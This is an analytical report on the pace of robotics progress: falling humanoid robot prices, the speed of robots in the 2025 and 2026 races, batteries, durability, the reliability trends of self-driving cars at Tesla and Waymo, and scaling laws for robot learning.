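| 2024 | 412 | 260,400 | 80,100 | 69% |
| 2025 | 5,215 | 166,400 | 61,300 | 63% |

Unitree's average price is falling more slowly than it was, according to the company's own figures. It halved in about 10 months between 2023 and 2024, but at the following year's pace it would take 19 months to halve again.

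The robots also got smaller. All five sold in 2023 were H1s, which are about 1.8 metres tall and weigh 47 kg (Unitree, 2026). The G1, released in 2024, is 1.32 metres tall and weighs 35 kg, and it quickly became the main seller. In 2025 the company added an even cheaper compact model, the R1, and a full-size one, the H2. Unitree attributes the lower average price to the G1 and to price cuts in 2025, made because its costs had fallen and competition had grown. It also warns that the prices of the five robots sold in 2023 are not comparable with later ones, because humanoids were scarce then and it could charge a lot for them.

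Unitree does not break its sales down by model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall in average price came from a shift to smaller robots. In principle, the shift could explain all of it. If every H1 still sold for 593,400 yuan and every G1 for its starting price of 85,000, H1s would need to make up only 100% of robots sold in 2023, 35% in 2024 and 16% in 2025 to produce the averages in the table. Unitree did cut prices, and it sells more expensive versions of the G1, so the shift explains less than the whole fall. But the averages alone can't rule out a large effect.

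The average price fell by 72% in two years while the average cost fell by only 16%, so 97% of the price drop, in yuan, came out of Unitree's gross profit per robot. The average cost rose in 2024 even though a G1 is cheaper to build than an H1, which is another sign that the first five robots make a poor baseline. From 2024 to 2025 the cost fell by 23%, a rate that would halve it in about 31 months, but the smaller models probably account for some of that too. Unitree can cut its markup only until the price reaches the cost, which averaged 61,300 yuan in 2025.

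Following one model over time would be a better measure. Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026) reported in June that Unitree had cut the starting price of the R1 from 39,900 to 29,900 yuan. If that took about a year, the halving time is around two and a half years. Prices may be falling more slowly than this, because Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* (2026) had already listed the R1 Air, which may be a more basic version, at 29,900 yuan in March.

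Full-size robots allow a rough price comparison over a longer period. If Righetti's old machine, the H1 of 2023 and the $50,000 robot of 2026 are about equivalent, the price had a halving time of five years up to 2023 and four years since. Those figures are too crude to distinguish four years from five, but they make it unlikely that the halving time has fallen to 13 months.

Unitree's robot dogs show how slowly prices can fall once a product is established. Their average price fell from 38,600 yuan in 2022 to 30,300 in 2025, a halving time of almost nine years. Costs fell faster, by 39% between 2023 and 2025, but Unitree kept much of the saving, and its gross margin on the dogs rose from 44% to 57%. Humanoid prices, by contrast, fell much faster than costs. If they start to follow the same pattern as the dogs' prices, the steep fall since 2023 will have been mainly the end of a premium that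 buyers paid while humanoids were scarce.

### Does Wright's law fit better?

Wright's law relates price to cumulative production. Unitree had sold 5 humanoids by the end of 2023, 417 by the end of 2024 and 5,632 by the end of 2025. Cumulative sales therefore doubled 6.4 times in the first interval and 3.8 times in the second, and the average price fell by 12% and then 11% per doubling. These rates are much closer together than the halving times of 10 and 19 months, so Wright's law fits these figures better than a constant halving time does.

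The fit is still weak evidence because it rests on two intervals, one of which starts from five robots that Unitree considers unrepresentative. The steady rate for prices may also be a coincidence, since Wright's law is about costs, and the average cost of a humanoid rose over the first interval and then fell by 7% per doubling over the second.

If the average price kept falling 11% with each doubling of cumulative sales, halving it again would take nearly six more doublings, to a total of about 320,000 humanoids. Unitree would reach that total in about 2032 if its yearly sales grew by 68% a year, the rate at which its total revenue grew in the first quarter of 2026. On the 13-month trend, the price would halve by early 2027. Prices could also drop faster for reasons unrelated to production experience. Unitree warns that demand for rented robots may cool and set off a price war.

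Most employers would also need more capable robots than the ones in these averages. The R1 Air costs about $4,300, while comparable foreign products cost from $30,000 to more than $130,000, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai* (2026). JPMorgan analysts put the cost of a robot ready for supply-chain work at about $120,000, according to The Daily Upside's *Humanoid Robots Can Outrun Usain Bolt, But Complex Tasks Are Taking Longer*. That is about 28 times the price of the R1 Air, which cannot do this work.

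### The races of 2025 and 2026

The jump in running speed was larger than any of the price cuts. In the 2025 Beijing half-marathon for humanoids, the winner took 2:40:42. In 2026 the D1, a robot from the smartphone maker Honor, finished in 50:26 without a person steering it. The human record is 57:20, which the Ugandan runner Jacob Kiplimo set in March 2026. Robots went from about a third of the human record speed to 14% above it in one year.

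The organisers added 20% to the times of remote-controlled robots. Another Honor robot, which was remote-controlled, finished first in 48:19, but the penalty raised its time to about 57:59. This placed it behind the D1 and two other autonomous Honor robots, which took about 51 and 53 minutes. Mint (2026) reported that about 40% of the robots navigated the course autonomously and people steered the rest.

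The share of robots that finish a race is a better measure of reliability than the winning time, which reflects only the best machine on the day. Only six of the 21 robots that started the 2025 half marathon finished it, according to Mukherjee's *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (2026). In 2026, one robot still fell at the line and another hit a barrier.

Sprint times improved about as dramatically. At the first World Humanoid Robot Games, in Beijing in 2025, the winner of the 100 metres took more than 20 seconds. In August 2026 Tiangong Ultra, from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, won the final for large robots in 8.64 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* notes that the robots ran in their own categories and conditions, so their times don't officially replace human records.

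### What made the robots faster

Running speed is stride length multiplied by strides per second. Longer legs give longer strides, and a leg with little weight near the foot can swing faster. The H1's strongest motors are at the knee and hip, with peak torques of about 360 and 220 newton-metres, compared with 59 at the ankle. Stronger motors are generally heavier, so this arrangement keeps most of the weight high on the leg. Honor designed the D1 to cut air resistance and gave it simple blade-like appendages instead of hands.

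Cooling matters because a motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, while the heat in its windings grows with the square of the current. Doubling the torque therefore produces four times the heat. A robot can run that hot for a few seconds in a backflip, but its motors would overheat during a 50-minute run. Honor adapted a liquid-cooling system from its phones, according to Live Science's *Humanoid robots have outpaced human runners in the half-marathon* (2026). Pipes run over the joint motors, and two small pumps circulate up to 6 litres of water a minute. If the water warms by 5 °C passing the motors, the full flow carries away about 2 kilowatts of heat, roughly the output of a domestic fan heater.

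Simulation lets developers find a good running style much faster than practice on a real robot, which would take months and break the robot many times. Developers typically start with thousands of virtual copies of a robot, each with a controller that moves its joints almost at random. The program rewards copies that run fast and stay upright, adjusts the controller towards what worked, and repeats this over a huge number of attempts. Developers also vary the floor's friction and the robot's weight from copy to copy, so that the controller still works when the real robot differs from the virtual ones.

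Leg length, cooling and simulation all contributed, but it's impossible to tell from the winning times alone how much each one did. Engineers can't repeat these gains every year the way they kept shrinking transistors. A leg can't keep doubling in length, and once the motors stay cool, something else becomes the limit, such as the battery.

### Why two races don't make a law

Two race results can't show that robots' running speed is growing exponentially, because a straight line or an S-curve would fit them equally well. The half-marathon winner's average speed rose from 7.9 to 25.1 km/h, a doubling time of about seven months. If that rate continued, the 2027 winner would average 80 km/h and finish in under 16 minutes, and the 2028 winner would average about 255 km/h. Air resistance alone makes this absurd, because the power needed to overcome it grows with the cube of speed. Going 3.2 times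 as fast takes about 32 times the power.

The rate also depends on the starting point. Unitree rates the H1, launched in August 2023, at 3.3 metres per second. Three years later, Tiangong Ultra averaged 11.6 metres per second in its final, which gives a doubling time of about 20 months. This comparison mixes two makers and two kinds of measurement, but it is no worse than comparing the two half-marathon winners. Results also vary within a single event: at the 2026 games, Tiangong Ultra set an early mark of 9.39 seconds and then ran 8.64, increasing its speed by 9% in at most five days.

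Several more races under the same rules would show whether the rate of improvement is changing. Publishing the median robot's time as well as the winner's would help even more, because one well-funded newcomer can cut the winning time sharply while most of the field does not improve. Honor, for example, took the top three places in 2026.

### From running to working

A floor is much easier for a running robot to deal with than an object in its hand. The floor is hard, mostly flat and doesn't move, and the robot repeats the same cycle several times a second, so it can correct a small error on the next step. When a robot picks things up, a bag sags, a plate slips, and a box may be heavier on one side than it looks. The robot has to notice this and change its grip before it drops the object, and the next object will behave differently. These contacts are also much harder to simulate accurately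 than a foot landing on a hard floor.

Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls a related weakness the "blind gymnast" problem. A robot trained in simulation can perform a routine superbly as long as the world matches the simulation, like a gymnast who has practised so often that she could do it blindfolded. If it meets an unexpected kerb, wall or child, it can't adapt and it falls. The Daily Upside reported that some sprinters at the 2026 games, where stopping was not part of the timed event, kept running until they crashed into a wall.

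Developers can add kerbs to the simulation, and this works for the hazards they think of. Some are building world models, neural networks that generate interactive video of a scene for the robot to practise in. These offer more varied surroundings but are unreliable in situations their own training data did not cover.

The D1 used sensors to find its way round 21 km of road, so it was not blind in Fan's sense. Keumars Afifi-Sabet, in Live Science, took this as proof that autonomous navigation is reliable enough for unstructured outdoor places at running speed. A few fast runs on a marked course, in a race where people steered most of the robots, are too little evidence for that claim.

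Unitree argues that its robots' stunts transfer to work. In February 2026 its robots performed martial arts on Chinese television, vaulting over tables and moving in formation at up to 4 metres per second. The company expects the software that coordinated them to be useful for plant inspection and parcel sorting, and thinks vaulting tables will help robots climb stairs and get through tight spaces. This is plausible for locomotion, and a robot that keeps its balance when something knocks it is safer to have around. But grasping and assembly need skills that vaulting a table doesn't exercise. Unitree acknowledges that most humanoids on the market are still in trials, with no large-scale commercial use in everyday settings.

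Bodies built for speed can even be worse at work. Unitree makes a version of the H1 with seven joints in each arm instead of four, which lets the robot turn and tilt its wrists. It weighs 70 kg instead of 47 and moves at less than 2 metres per second instead of 3.3. Honor's assistant robot, which has five-fingered hands, has a top speed of 4 km/h, about a sixth of the D1's average. (Live Science identifies this robot as the one that ran 48:19 under remote control, which can't be right if the top speed is.)

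### Batteries

The G1 runs for about two hours on a charge, a quarter of a working day. A bigger battery helps less than one might expect, because the robot has to carry it. If power use is proportional to total weight, the running time is

t = e × m / (p × (m + r))

where e is the energy stored per kilogram of battery, m is the battery's weight, p is the power the robot uses per kilogram and r is the weight of everything else. Suppose the battery makes up 3.5 kg of a 35 kg robot that runs for two hours. Doubling the battery gives 3.6 hours instead of four. An eight-hour shift would take 21 kg of battery, six times as much, and the robot would weigh over 50 kg before anyone strengthened its legs to carry the load.

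Better cells avoid this problem, since doubling e doubles the running time with no extra weight, but cells improve slowly. The first commercial lithium-ion cells, in 1991, stored around 80 watt-hours per kilogram, and good ones now store 250 to 300, which is a doubling roughly every 20 years. At that rate, better cells alone would take about 40 years to raise the running time from two hours to eight. The energy supply is therefore one part of the body that isn't improving at anything like the pace of Moore's law. Indoor robots can swap batteries or recharge between jobs, so short running times needn't keep them out of warehouses.

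### Touch

The best robot hands now match or exceed the dexterity of human hands, according to the Hindustan Times, but Righetti says they can't match a human hand's sensitivity. People can easily find a single grain of sand by touch, or notice a slight difference in temperature between two objects. A person's palm and fingers have around 17,000 touch receptors. Covering a robot hand with that many sensors would be difficult, and someone would also have to write or train software to use their signals.

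Touch also has no obvious unit. Engineers could count sensors per square centimetre, or measure the smallest force a fingertip detects or how quickly it detects a slip. A hand could double its score on one of these measures without improving on the others, and none of them directly predicts whether the robot can find a key in a pocket. Dexterity has no obvious unit either, so a claim that robot hands have caught up with human hands depends heavily on which movements researchers tested.

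### Wear

Building a robot that can do a task once is much easier than building one that can do it hundreds of times a day for years, especially in a dusty factory or a greasy kitchen. One reason is that wires break after enough bending. Reflex, a Brooklyn company that makes a two-metre robot on a wheeled base, wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends. At one bend per second, that many bends would take about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of eight-hour shifts. A half-marathon is a poor test of this durability, because a robot that covers three metres with each full stride bends each knee only about 7,000 times during the race, less than 0.04% of Reflex's target.

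Having many joints makes the problem worse. The G1 has between 23 and 43, depending on the version. If a robot has 40 joints and each fails at random about once every 20,000 working hours, a joint will fail about every 500 hours on average, or every three months if the robot works one eight-hour shift each weekday. For the robot to average a year between failures, each joint would have to fail a quarter as often.

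Legged robots have a particular problem with gear wear, because each footstep sends a shock up into the gearbox and conventional stiff gears don't withstand repeated impacts well. Unitree has designed gearboxes that give slightly and spread the load over several gears, but its prospectus lists the design as still in trial production.

Unitree also says that its padding and sliding motor mounts reduce the peak force of a fall by 30% to 50% and the failure rate of joints and electronics by at least 30%. A 30% drop in the failure rate would increase the mean time between failures by 43%, or about half a doubling. This would be a useful gain, but without the starting failure rate we can't tell how many hours the robots last.

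Warranty costs could serve as a rough public measure of durability, because they rise when products break. Unitree's were about 2.1 million yuan in 2023, or 1.3% of revenue, but nearly all of that revenue came from products other than humanoids. A series of such figures for humanoids alone would be better evidence of their readiness for work than another sprint record. The figures would still need careful interpretation, because robots used for dancing wear out at a different rate from those used for work.

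### Who buys humanoids

More than 60% of the robots shipped between January and June 2026 went to entertainers, researchers and companies collecting training data, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in the Hindustan Times. Gasgoo reported that universities and research institutions are the main buyers of Unitree's humanoids. The Standard's *What is Unitree and why are China's humanoid robot makers racing* (2026) also lists government-backed projects as buyers, which use the robots for education and demonstrations. It notes that humanoids still struggle to do varied tasks for long periods without help.

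These buyers have been enough to raise Unitree's humanoid sales a thousandfold in two years, but the number of laboratories and stage shows is limited. Reaching 320,000 robots would probably require factories, warehouses or households to buy them too. Robots sold for data collection may help open those markets by producing the training data that robot models lack. Entertainment and research give manufacturers less reason to make robots durable, because a theatre or laboratory can keep a technician nearby and tolerate breakdowns that would stop a production line.

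## Self-driving cars and the growth of reliability

Self-driving cars provide the best public evidence of how quickly a robot's reliability grows, because they do one job and owners, companies and regulators have counted their failures for years. Reliability matters because a taxi company can't take the driver out of a car that often fails. In this section, a generation means a version of the driving software, and the measures cover only reliability, which is one part of human equivalence.

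DARPA, a research agency of the US military, organised the first big public tests. In its 2004 race across the Mojave Desert, the best vehicle covered less than 8 miles of the roughly 140-mile course. In 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and in 2007 six finished 60 miles of mock city streets with other traffic. A taxi service has to repeat that kind of success thousands of times a day. Waymo, which started in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). That was 13 years after the city race and 25 years after Navlab V steered itself for most of the way across the United States.

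### METR's estimate for Tesla

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the time horizon to other fields, including Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). This software steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the owner has to watch the road and take over when it makes a mistake.

In most fields, METR fitted the same curve of success against task length that it uses for software tasks to published test scores. For driving, it used the mean time between failures, because driving isn't divided into separately scored tasks and a drive can go wrong at any moment. It counted an hour of driving without a disengagement (the driver taking over from the self-driving software) as success at a one-hour task.

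The data came from the FSD Community Tracker, a website that pools reports from Tesla owners. METR dropped software versions with few city or highway miles and gave the two kinds of road equal weight. It converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. Finally, it multiplied the mean time between failures by ln 2, or about 0.69, to get the time within which a car has a 50% chance of failing, assuming a constant failure rate.

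At about the time of METR's post, FSD was going roughly 340 miles between critical disengagements, according to Fortune (2025). The tracker uses "critical" for takeovers that prevent something unsafe, such as an accident or running a red light. With half the distance at each speed, 340 miles takes 8.5 hours, which gives a 50% horizon of 5.9 hours. (METR refers only to "disengagements". Counting the non-critical ones too, such as being in the wrong lane, would make the horizon shorter.)

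METR found that the horizon for Tesla's self-driving software was doubling about every 20 months. Horizons on software and reasoning tests were doubling every two to six months, roughly three to ten times as fast.

METR acknowledges two weaknesses in the estimate. Owners may turn FSD on only where they expect it to work well, which would make it look more reliable than it is. Tesla was also probably far behind Waymo, which doesn't publish the data METR would need. The 20-month figure therefore describes Tesla's progress rather than that of the best self-driving cars.

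### Has Tesla's progress sped up?

Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, analysed newer data from the same website, counting only critical disengagements:

| FSD version | Miles between critical disengagements |
|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 128 |
| 11.4.4 | 208 |
| 12.6.4 | 209 |
| 13.2.9 | 395 |
| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 |
| All of version 14, to June 2026 | 1,950 |

Roth fitted a trend that gives the most weight to recent versions and got a doubling time of 0.97 years. Nearly all of the speed-up comes from version 14. The distance doubled about every 22 months between version 10.12.2 (mid-2022) and version 13.2.9 (May 2025), which is close to METR's estimate. It then doubled about every six months up to June 2026.

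The last row overstates the gain because it includes version 14.1. A few early testers of that version averaged 9,300 city miles between critical disengagements, but the average fell sharply once more people used version 14. If the series ends at 14.2.2.5, the doubling time since 2022 is about 15 months. The distance hardly changed between versions 11 and 12, even though Tesla had replaced hand-written driving rules with a neural network. One large jump after a flat stretch is weak evidence that the doubling time is shrinking.

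Elon Musk praised an earlier jump in the tracker's figures as exponential, but Fortune (2025) reported that in city driving alone, the distance between critical disengagements had risen only from 21 miles to 40. On highways, the improvement looked much more linear once observers left out builds from before the switch to a neural network.

Reliability also gets harder to measure as it improves. Roth found that 76% of testers' records for version 14 contain no critical disengagement, so a few events determine the average. If a car covers n miles without failing, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n per mile. Roth estimates that Waymo removed its safety drivers when its cars were going the equivalent of 48,000 miles between critical disengagements. Testers would need to drive 144,000 miles without a failure to show that a car had reached that level.

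Tesla is 4.6 doublings short of it. Tesla would close the gap in about 2031 on Roth's trend, or in early 2034 at METR's rate of one doubling every 20 months. But Roth's 90% interval covers roughly a hundredfold range of distances by 2032.

Tesla's cars now count how far the owner has gone without disengaging FSD, which gives drivers another reason not to take over. One driver reached 25,000 miles, according to InsideEVs' *Critics Slam Tesla's Gamification Of FSD As Driver Hits 25,000-Mile Streak*. If every driver had a critical disengagement once per 1,950 miles on average, the chance of going 25,000 miles without one would be exp(−12.8), or about one in 370,000. He may have driven on easier roads or tolerated mistakes that other people would correct. One of his videos shows the car driving past a do-not-enter sign.

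Crash statistics depend less on a driver's patience, but with FSD they measure the software and the driver together. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission to European regulators, reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in Teslas driven manually with active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather or time of day. According to Roth, Tesla reports one major crash per 5.3 million miles with FSD on, so drivers make about 2,700 critical takeovers for every major crash. Many of those takeovers were not needed to prevent a crash, but the ratio suggests how much the driver may contribute. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) counted 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal. Without the number of miles driven that month, those counts can't show whether the systems are getting better or worse.

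In January 2026 Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis, although remote operators could still take control. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) reports that the cars without monitors drove nearly 2 million miles through September and had 24 crashes. That is about 12 per million miles, but with so few crashes the true rate could plausibly be between 8 and 18.

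### Waymo's growth and Waymo's ability

Waymo has driven over 130 times as far without a driver. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271 million driverless miles, up from 96 million a year earlier, so the total was doubling every eight months. But that total would keep growing even if Waymo stopped adding cars. The distance driven in each half-year grew more slowly, from about 74 million miles in the second half of 2025 to 101 million in the first half of 2026, which is a doubling time of about 13 months.

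Waymo's fleet had more than 3,600 cars in 13 metropolitan areas by September 2026, according to Bloomberg figures in Herger (2026), *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*. Ridership growth has slowed. Weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling every five months, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* projected that they could reach a million by early 2026 at that rate. In California, where Waymo has most of its cars, it gave about 357,000 rides a week in September 2026. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, puts that 50% above September 2025, a doubling time of 20 months.

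These figures measure how many cars Waymo has bought, how many permits it holds and how many people want a ride. To track ability, we need the failure rate per mile. The table shows how much lower Waymo's crash rates were than those of human drivers in the same areas, averaged over all its driverless miles so far. The four rows come, in order, from EVMagz, a Waymo update, Waymo (2026) and the safety page on Waymo's website.

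| Data through | Driverless miles | Serious-injury crashes | Crashes that set off an airbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 96 million | 91% fewer | 79% fewer |
| December 2025 | 170 million | 92% fewer | 83% fewer |
| March 2026 | Over 220 million | 94% fewer | 82% fewer |
| June 2026 | 271 million | 95% fewer | 82% fewer |

The mileage nearly tripled in a year while the crash rates changed little. The apparent steady progress in the serious-injury column depends on very few events. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had three such crashes by June 2026, where human drivers would have had 58. The airbag column is based on more crashes, about 80. If the human rate stayed the same, Waymo's rate of airbag crashes fell from 21% of the human rate in the miles up to June 2025 to about 17% in the year after. At that pace, halving the rate would take several years.

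Part of the reason may be that other drivers cause many of the remaining crashes. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault. It had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end crashes. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of its injury crashes, and better software can prevent only some of those in which another car hits a Waymo from behind. If so, this measure of reliability will flatten like an S-curve even if the driving keeps improving.

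The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, checked the comparison independently. It used reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024 that were serious enough that a person would normally have told the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, close to the company's own figure of 82%. There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than people in the places where they drive, which Quartz (2026) notes are all urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. There is too little data to tell how often the cars kill people, because at the US average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, 271 million miles would produce only about three deaths.

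More recent data from California look better but are erratic. Collisions of any severity fell from about 10 per million miles in the second quarter of 2026 to 6.0 in the third, the lowest rate in seven quarters. Part of the drop reflects more driving without passengers, which rose to 48% of all miles. The rate per 100,000 trips was 7.1 in the last quarter of 2025, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*. By Hubbard's figures, it was still about 6.9 in the second quarter of 2026 but fell to 4.9 in the third, and Waymo's cars were off the freeways for the first month of the third quarter.

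What counts as a failure matters more than any of these changes. Waymo's remote staff assisted stopped cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about once every 200 miles. Serious-injury crashes have occurred about once every 90 million miles. Counting only these crashes, instead of remote assistance, makes the mean distance between failures more than 400,000 times longer.

### The cost of reliability

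A 50% horizon says little about whether a robot is reliable enough to use, and the gap between 50% and 99% can take years to close. If failures come at a constant rate λ, the probability of getting through a time t without one is

p(t) = exp(−λt)

The mean time between failures is 1/λ. The longest task that a robot completes with success rate p is therefore

t = −ln(p) / λ

For a success rate of 50%, −ln(p) is 0.693. For 99% it is 0.01005, so the 99% horizon is 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Since 2^6.1 is about 69, a robot that completes a task half the time must have its horizon double 6.1 times before it completes the task 99% of the time. The table shows how long this would take at METR's estimate of Tesla's doubling time and at the seven-month doubling time for software.

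| Success rate | Times shorter than the 50% horizon | Doublings needed | Wait at 20 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 years | 1 year |
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 years | 1.6 years |
| 99% | 69 | 6.1 | 10 years | 3.6 years |
| 99.9% | 693 | 9.4 | 16 years | 5.5 years |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 12.8 | 21 years | 7.4 years |

Beyond 99%, each additional nine requires a failure rate ten times lower, which takes 3.3 more doublings. For Tesla's version 14, 1,950 miles takes about 49 hours at METR's assumed speeds. That gives a 50% horizon of 34 hours but a 99% horizon of only 29 minutes, about the length of a commute.

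The waits in the table assume that the horizons at every success rate double at the same pace. This must be true if the failure rate is constant, because the horizons are then all proportional to 1/λ. METR also expects software horizons at high success rates to follow a similar trend, because its 50% and 80% trends are similar. But on OpenAI's research tasks, the 80% horizon hardly grew while the 50% horizon more than doubled, which is a reason to doubt the assumption.

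### When the failure rate isn't constant

Failure rates vary with conditions, which usually widens the gap between the 50% and 99% horizons. Suppose half of a car's trips are on easy roads, where it fails on average once per 100 hours, and half are on hard roads, where it fails once an hour. On a random trip, it has a 50% chance of lasting 3.4 hours without a failure and a 99% chance of lasting 72 seconds. The ratio between these times is 170, compared with 69 for a constant failure rate, which adds about 1.3 doublings. The ratio grows because long trips on easy roads raise the 50% horizon, while failures on hard roads keep the 99% horizon short.

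Software tasks show a similar pattern. METR credits the philosopher Toby Ord with observing that if errors compound from step to step, success should fall exponentially with task length. A constant failure rate would make the 80% horizon 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, but METR measured it at four to six times shorter. On METR's logistic curve, the 99% horizon is roughly 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, which would raise the table's figure for software from 3.6 years to about 4.5.

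Wear has the opposite effect. A new gearbox rarely breaks in its first week, and its failure rate rises as the teeth wear down. Engineers often model this with p(t) = exp(−(t/τ)^k), where τ sets the timescale and k is greater than 1 if the failure rate rises with age. With k at 2, the 50% horizon is only 8.3 times as long as the 99% horizon, or about three doublings. The constant-rate formula therefore fits a robot's gears and cables poorly, even if it roughly describes its software errors.

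Failures can also happen at the same time. Roth found that one software build, 14.3.2, brought back unnecessary sudden braking and navigation errors in many cars at once. A factory with 100 robots running the same software can't count on 99 of them to keep working when one fails.

### Is driving a fair guide to other robots?

One objection to using self-driving cars to predict progress in other robots is that errors by the cars kill people, so companies and regulators limit their use. Regulators do slow deployment. Waymo needed California's approval to expand to Sacramento and San Diego, and Tesla wants exemptions from European rules that limit how hard FSD may corner and when it may start a manoeuvre itself.

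But METR's estimate of 20 months uses reports from owners who already had the software, so waiting for permission to remove the driver explains little of it. Tesla also has an advantage that few robot makers share, because those owners have driven more than 6.5 billion miles with FSD on, supervising it without pay. If reliability grew slowly with that much experience, makers of factory and home robots can't assume that theirs will grow faster. Driving is also simpler in some ways than the work those robots do, because a car doesn't have to handle objects.

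The danger of driving has more effect on how reliable a robot must be before anyone will use it. Going by Waymo's benchmark, a human driver has a crash that sets off an airbag about once every 620,000 miles, or 20,000 hours at 30 mph. A robot that folds laundry might be good enough if it failed once every 160 hours. That standard is seven doublings lower, so a robot improving at Tesla's rate would reach it nearly 12 years sooner.

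Like self-driving cars, factory and home robots need to run for long periods without failing, even when their mistakes are harmless. If each of 100 robots in a warehouse fails once every 160 working hours, staff have to deal with a failure every 96 minutes on average. At home there may be nobody to help, and some chores involve knives, hot pans or small children. The reliability a robot needs therefore depends on the job. Folding laundry should need less than driving, but lifting a frail person out of bed may need as much.

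A company can reduce how reliable its robots need to be by having remote staff help them, as Waymo does. Its cars can run a taxi service while needing help every 200 miles because they usually stop and wait for it. The amount of help per mile was the same in the second and third quarters of 2026, so the number of requests grows with the mileage. Remote help also adds risks when a person takes over the controls. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla robotaxi, and in four of them the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. A robot that is carrying a person can't safely stop halfway through the lift, as a laundry robot can halfway through a shirt.

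## Scaling laws for robot learning

Engineers can plot a self-driving car's reliability over time because the car does the same job every year. Researchers who train robots to handle objects rarely have such a series, so they usually plot performance against the amount of training data, the size of the model or the computing used to train it. If the points follow a regular curve, its formula is called a scaling law, and developers can use it to estimate how much a larger dataset would improve performance. In this section, a generation means a version of the controlling model. The measures cover at most the success rate, not speed, cost or hours between failures.

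### Learning from demonstrations

A robot's policy is the program that turns camera images and joint readings into movements. In imitation learning, a person performs a task many times, often by teleoperating the robot, while a computer records the images, joint readings and commands. A neural network then learns to predict the person's next movements from the images and joint readings. In a vision-language-action model, the network also receives a written instruction such as "put the cup in the sink". Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text from the web.

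*Mind to Hand* (2025), a paper from the robot maker Astribot, gives the standard training goal, which is to maximise the average over all demonstrations of

log π(a | o, ℓ)

Here o is the sensor data, ℓ is the instruction, a is the next stretch of the demonstrator's movements, and π is the probability the network assigns to those movements. Astribot's model predicts up to 1.33 seconds of movement at a time.

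A network can predict recorded movements well and still fail at the task. If the gripper drifts a centimetre away from every position in the demonstrations, the network has no example to follow, so its next movement is likely to be worse. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, cites a worst-case result. If the network errs with probability ε at each step, its shortfall from the demonstrator's performance over T steps can grow as T²ε, so doubling the length of a chore could quadruple the shortfall. If an expert labels the situations the robot gets into with the correct actions, the growth can fall to roughly T. It therefore matters whether a scaling study measures prediction error or completed tasks.

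The simplest scaling law is

E = k × D^(−α)

where E is the error, D is the amount of data, k is a constant and α sets how quickly the error falls. Model size or training computing can take the place of D. On a chart with two logarithmic axes, the law is a straight line with slope −α. If a robot fails 40% of the time after 1,000 demonstrations and α is 0.25, it will fail 20% of the time after 16,000 and 10% after 256,000. Many researchers add a constant for the error that remains however much data they collect.

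### Studies that count completed tasks

The broadest evidence comes from Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, who searched 327 papers for experiments that varied data, model size or computing and reported success rates. Only 13% of the papers had any. The authors fitted a separate curve to each experiment with at least three data points and averaged the exponents:

| What grew | Fitted curves | Average α | Increase that halves the error |
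|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 131 | 0.276 | 12 times |
| Model size | 34 | 0.246 | 17 times |
| Training computing | 24 | 0.141 | 136 times |

All the computing results come from one paper. Sartor and Thompson also calculated the increases from the median exponents, which are lower, and got 24 times for data and 736 times for computing.

More data helped much more on tasks that resembled the training examples. Halving the error took about 6 times as much data on familiar tasks (average exponent 0.389) and nearly 90 times as much on unfamiliar ones (0.155). A general-purpose robot would constantly meet unfamiliar tasks, so the lower exponent is more relevant to human equivalence.

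The curves fit well, with a median R² of 0.93, compared with 0.60 for straight lines. But the formula has three adjustable constants, and a curve with three constants can usually pass through three points almost exactly. In the median data experiment, the amount of data varied only tenfold. The averages also leave out the 13% of fits with exponents outside 0 to 1, including any in which more data made the robot worse.

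Sartor and Thompson conclude that robots gain more from extra data and computing than language models do, because scaling exponents for language are typically below 0.1. But the exponents are hard to compare, because those for language describe how well a model predicts the next word, while those for robots describe failed tasks. A small improvement in prediction can produce a large improvement in task success.

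To find out which kind of data matters, Lin and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers, trained policies for single tasks, and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. People scored the trials, so the study measures task performance. In environments and with objects new to the robot, performance improved roughly as a power law in the number of training environments and objects, but extra demonstrations in the same environments soon stopped helping. Sartor and Thompson give the exponents as 0.446 to 0.844, which means that two to five times as many environments or objects would halve the error.

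This could explain part of the low average for unfamiliar tasks, since many datasets contain thousands of demonstrations from a few laboratories. It also makes hours of recording a poor unit for D. A thousand hours in one kitchen may improve a policy less than a hundred hours spread over fifty kitchens. Ai, Dai and colleagues varied the robot instead of the room. They trained one walking policy on about 1,000 simulated robot bodies and found that it also worked on real robots without further training.

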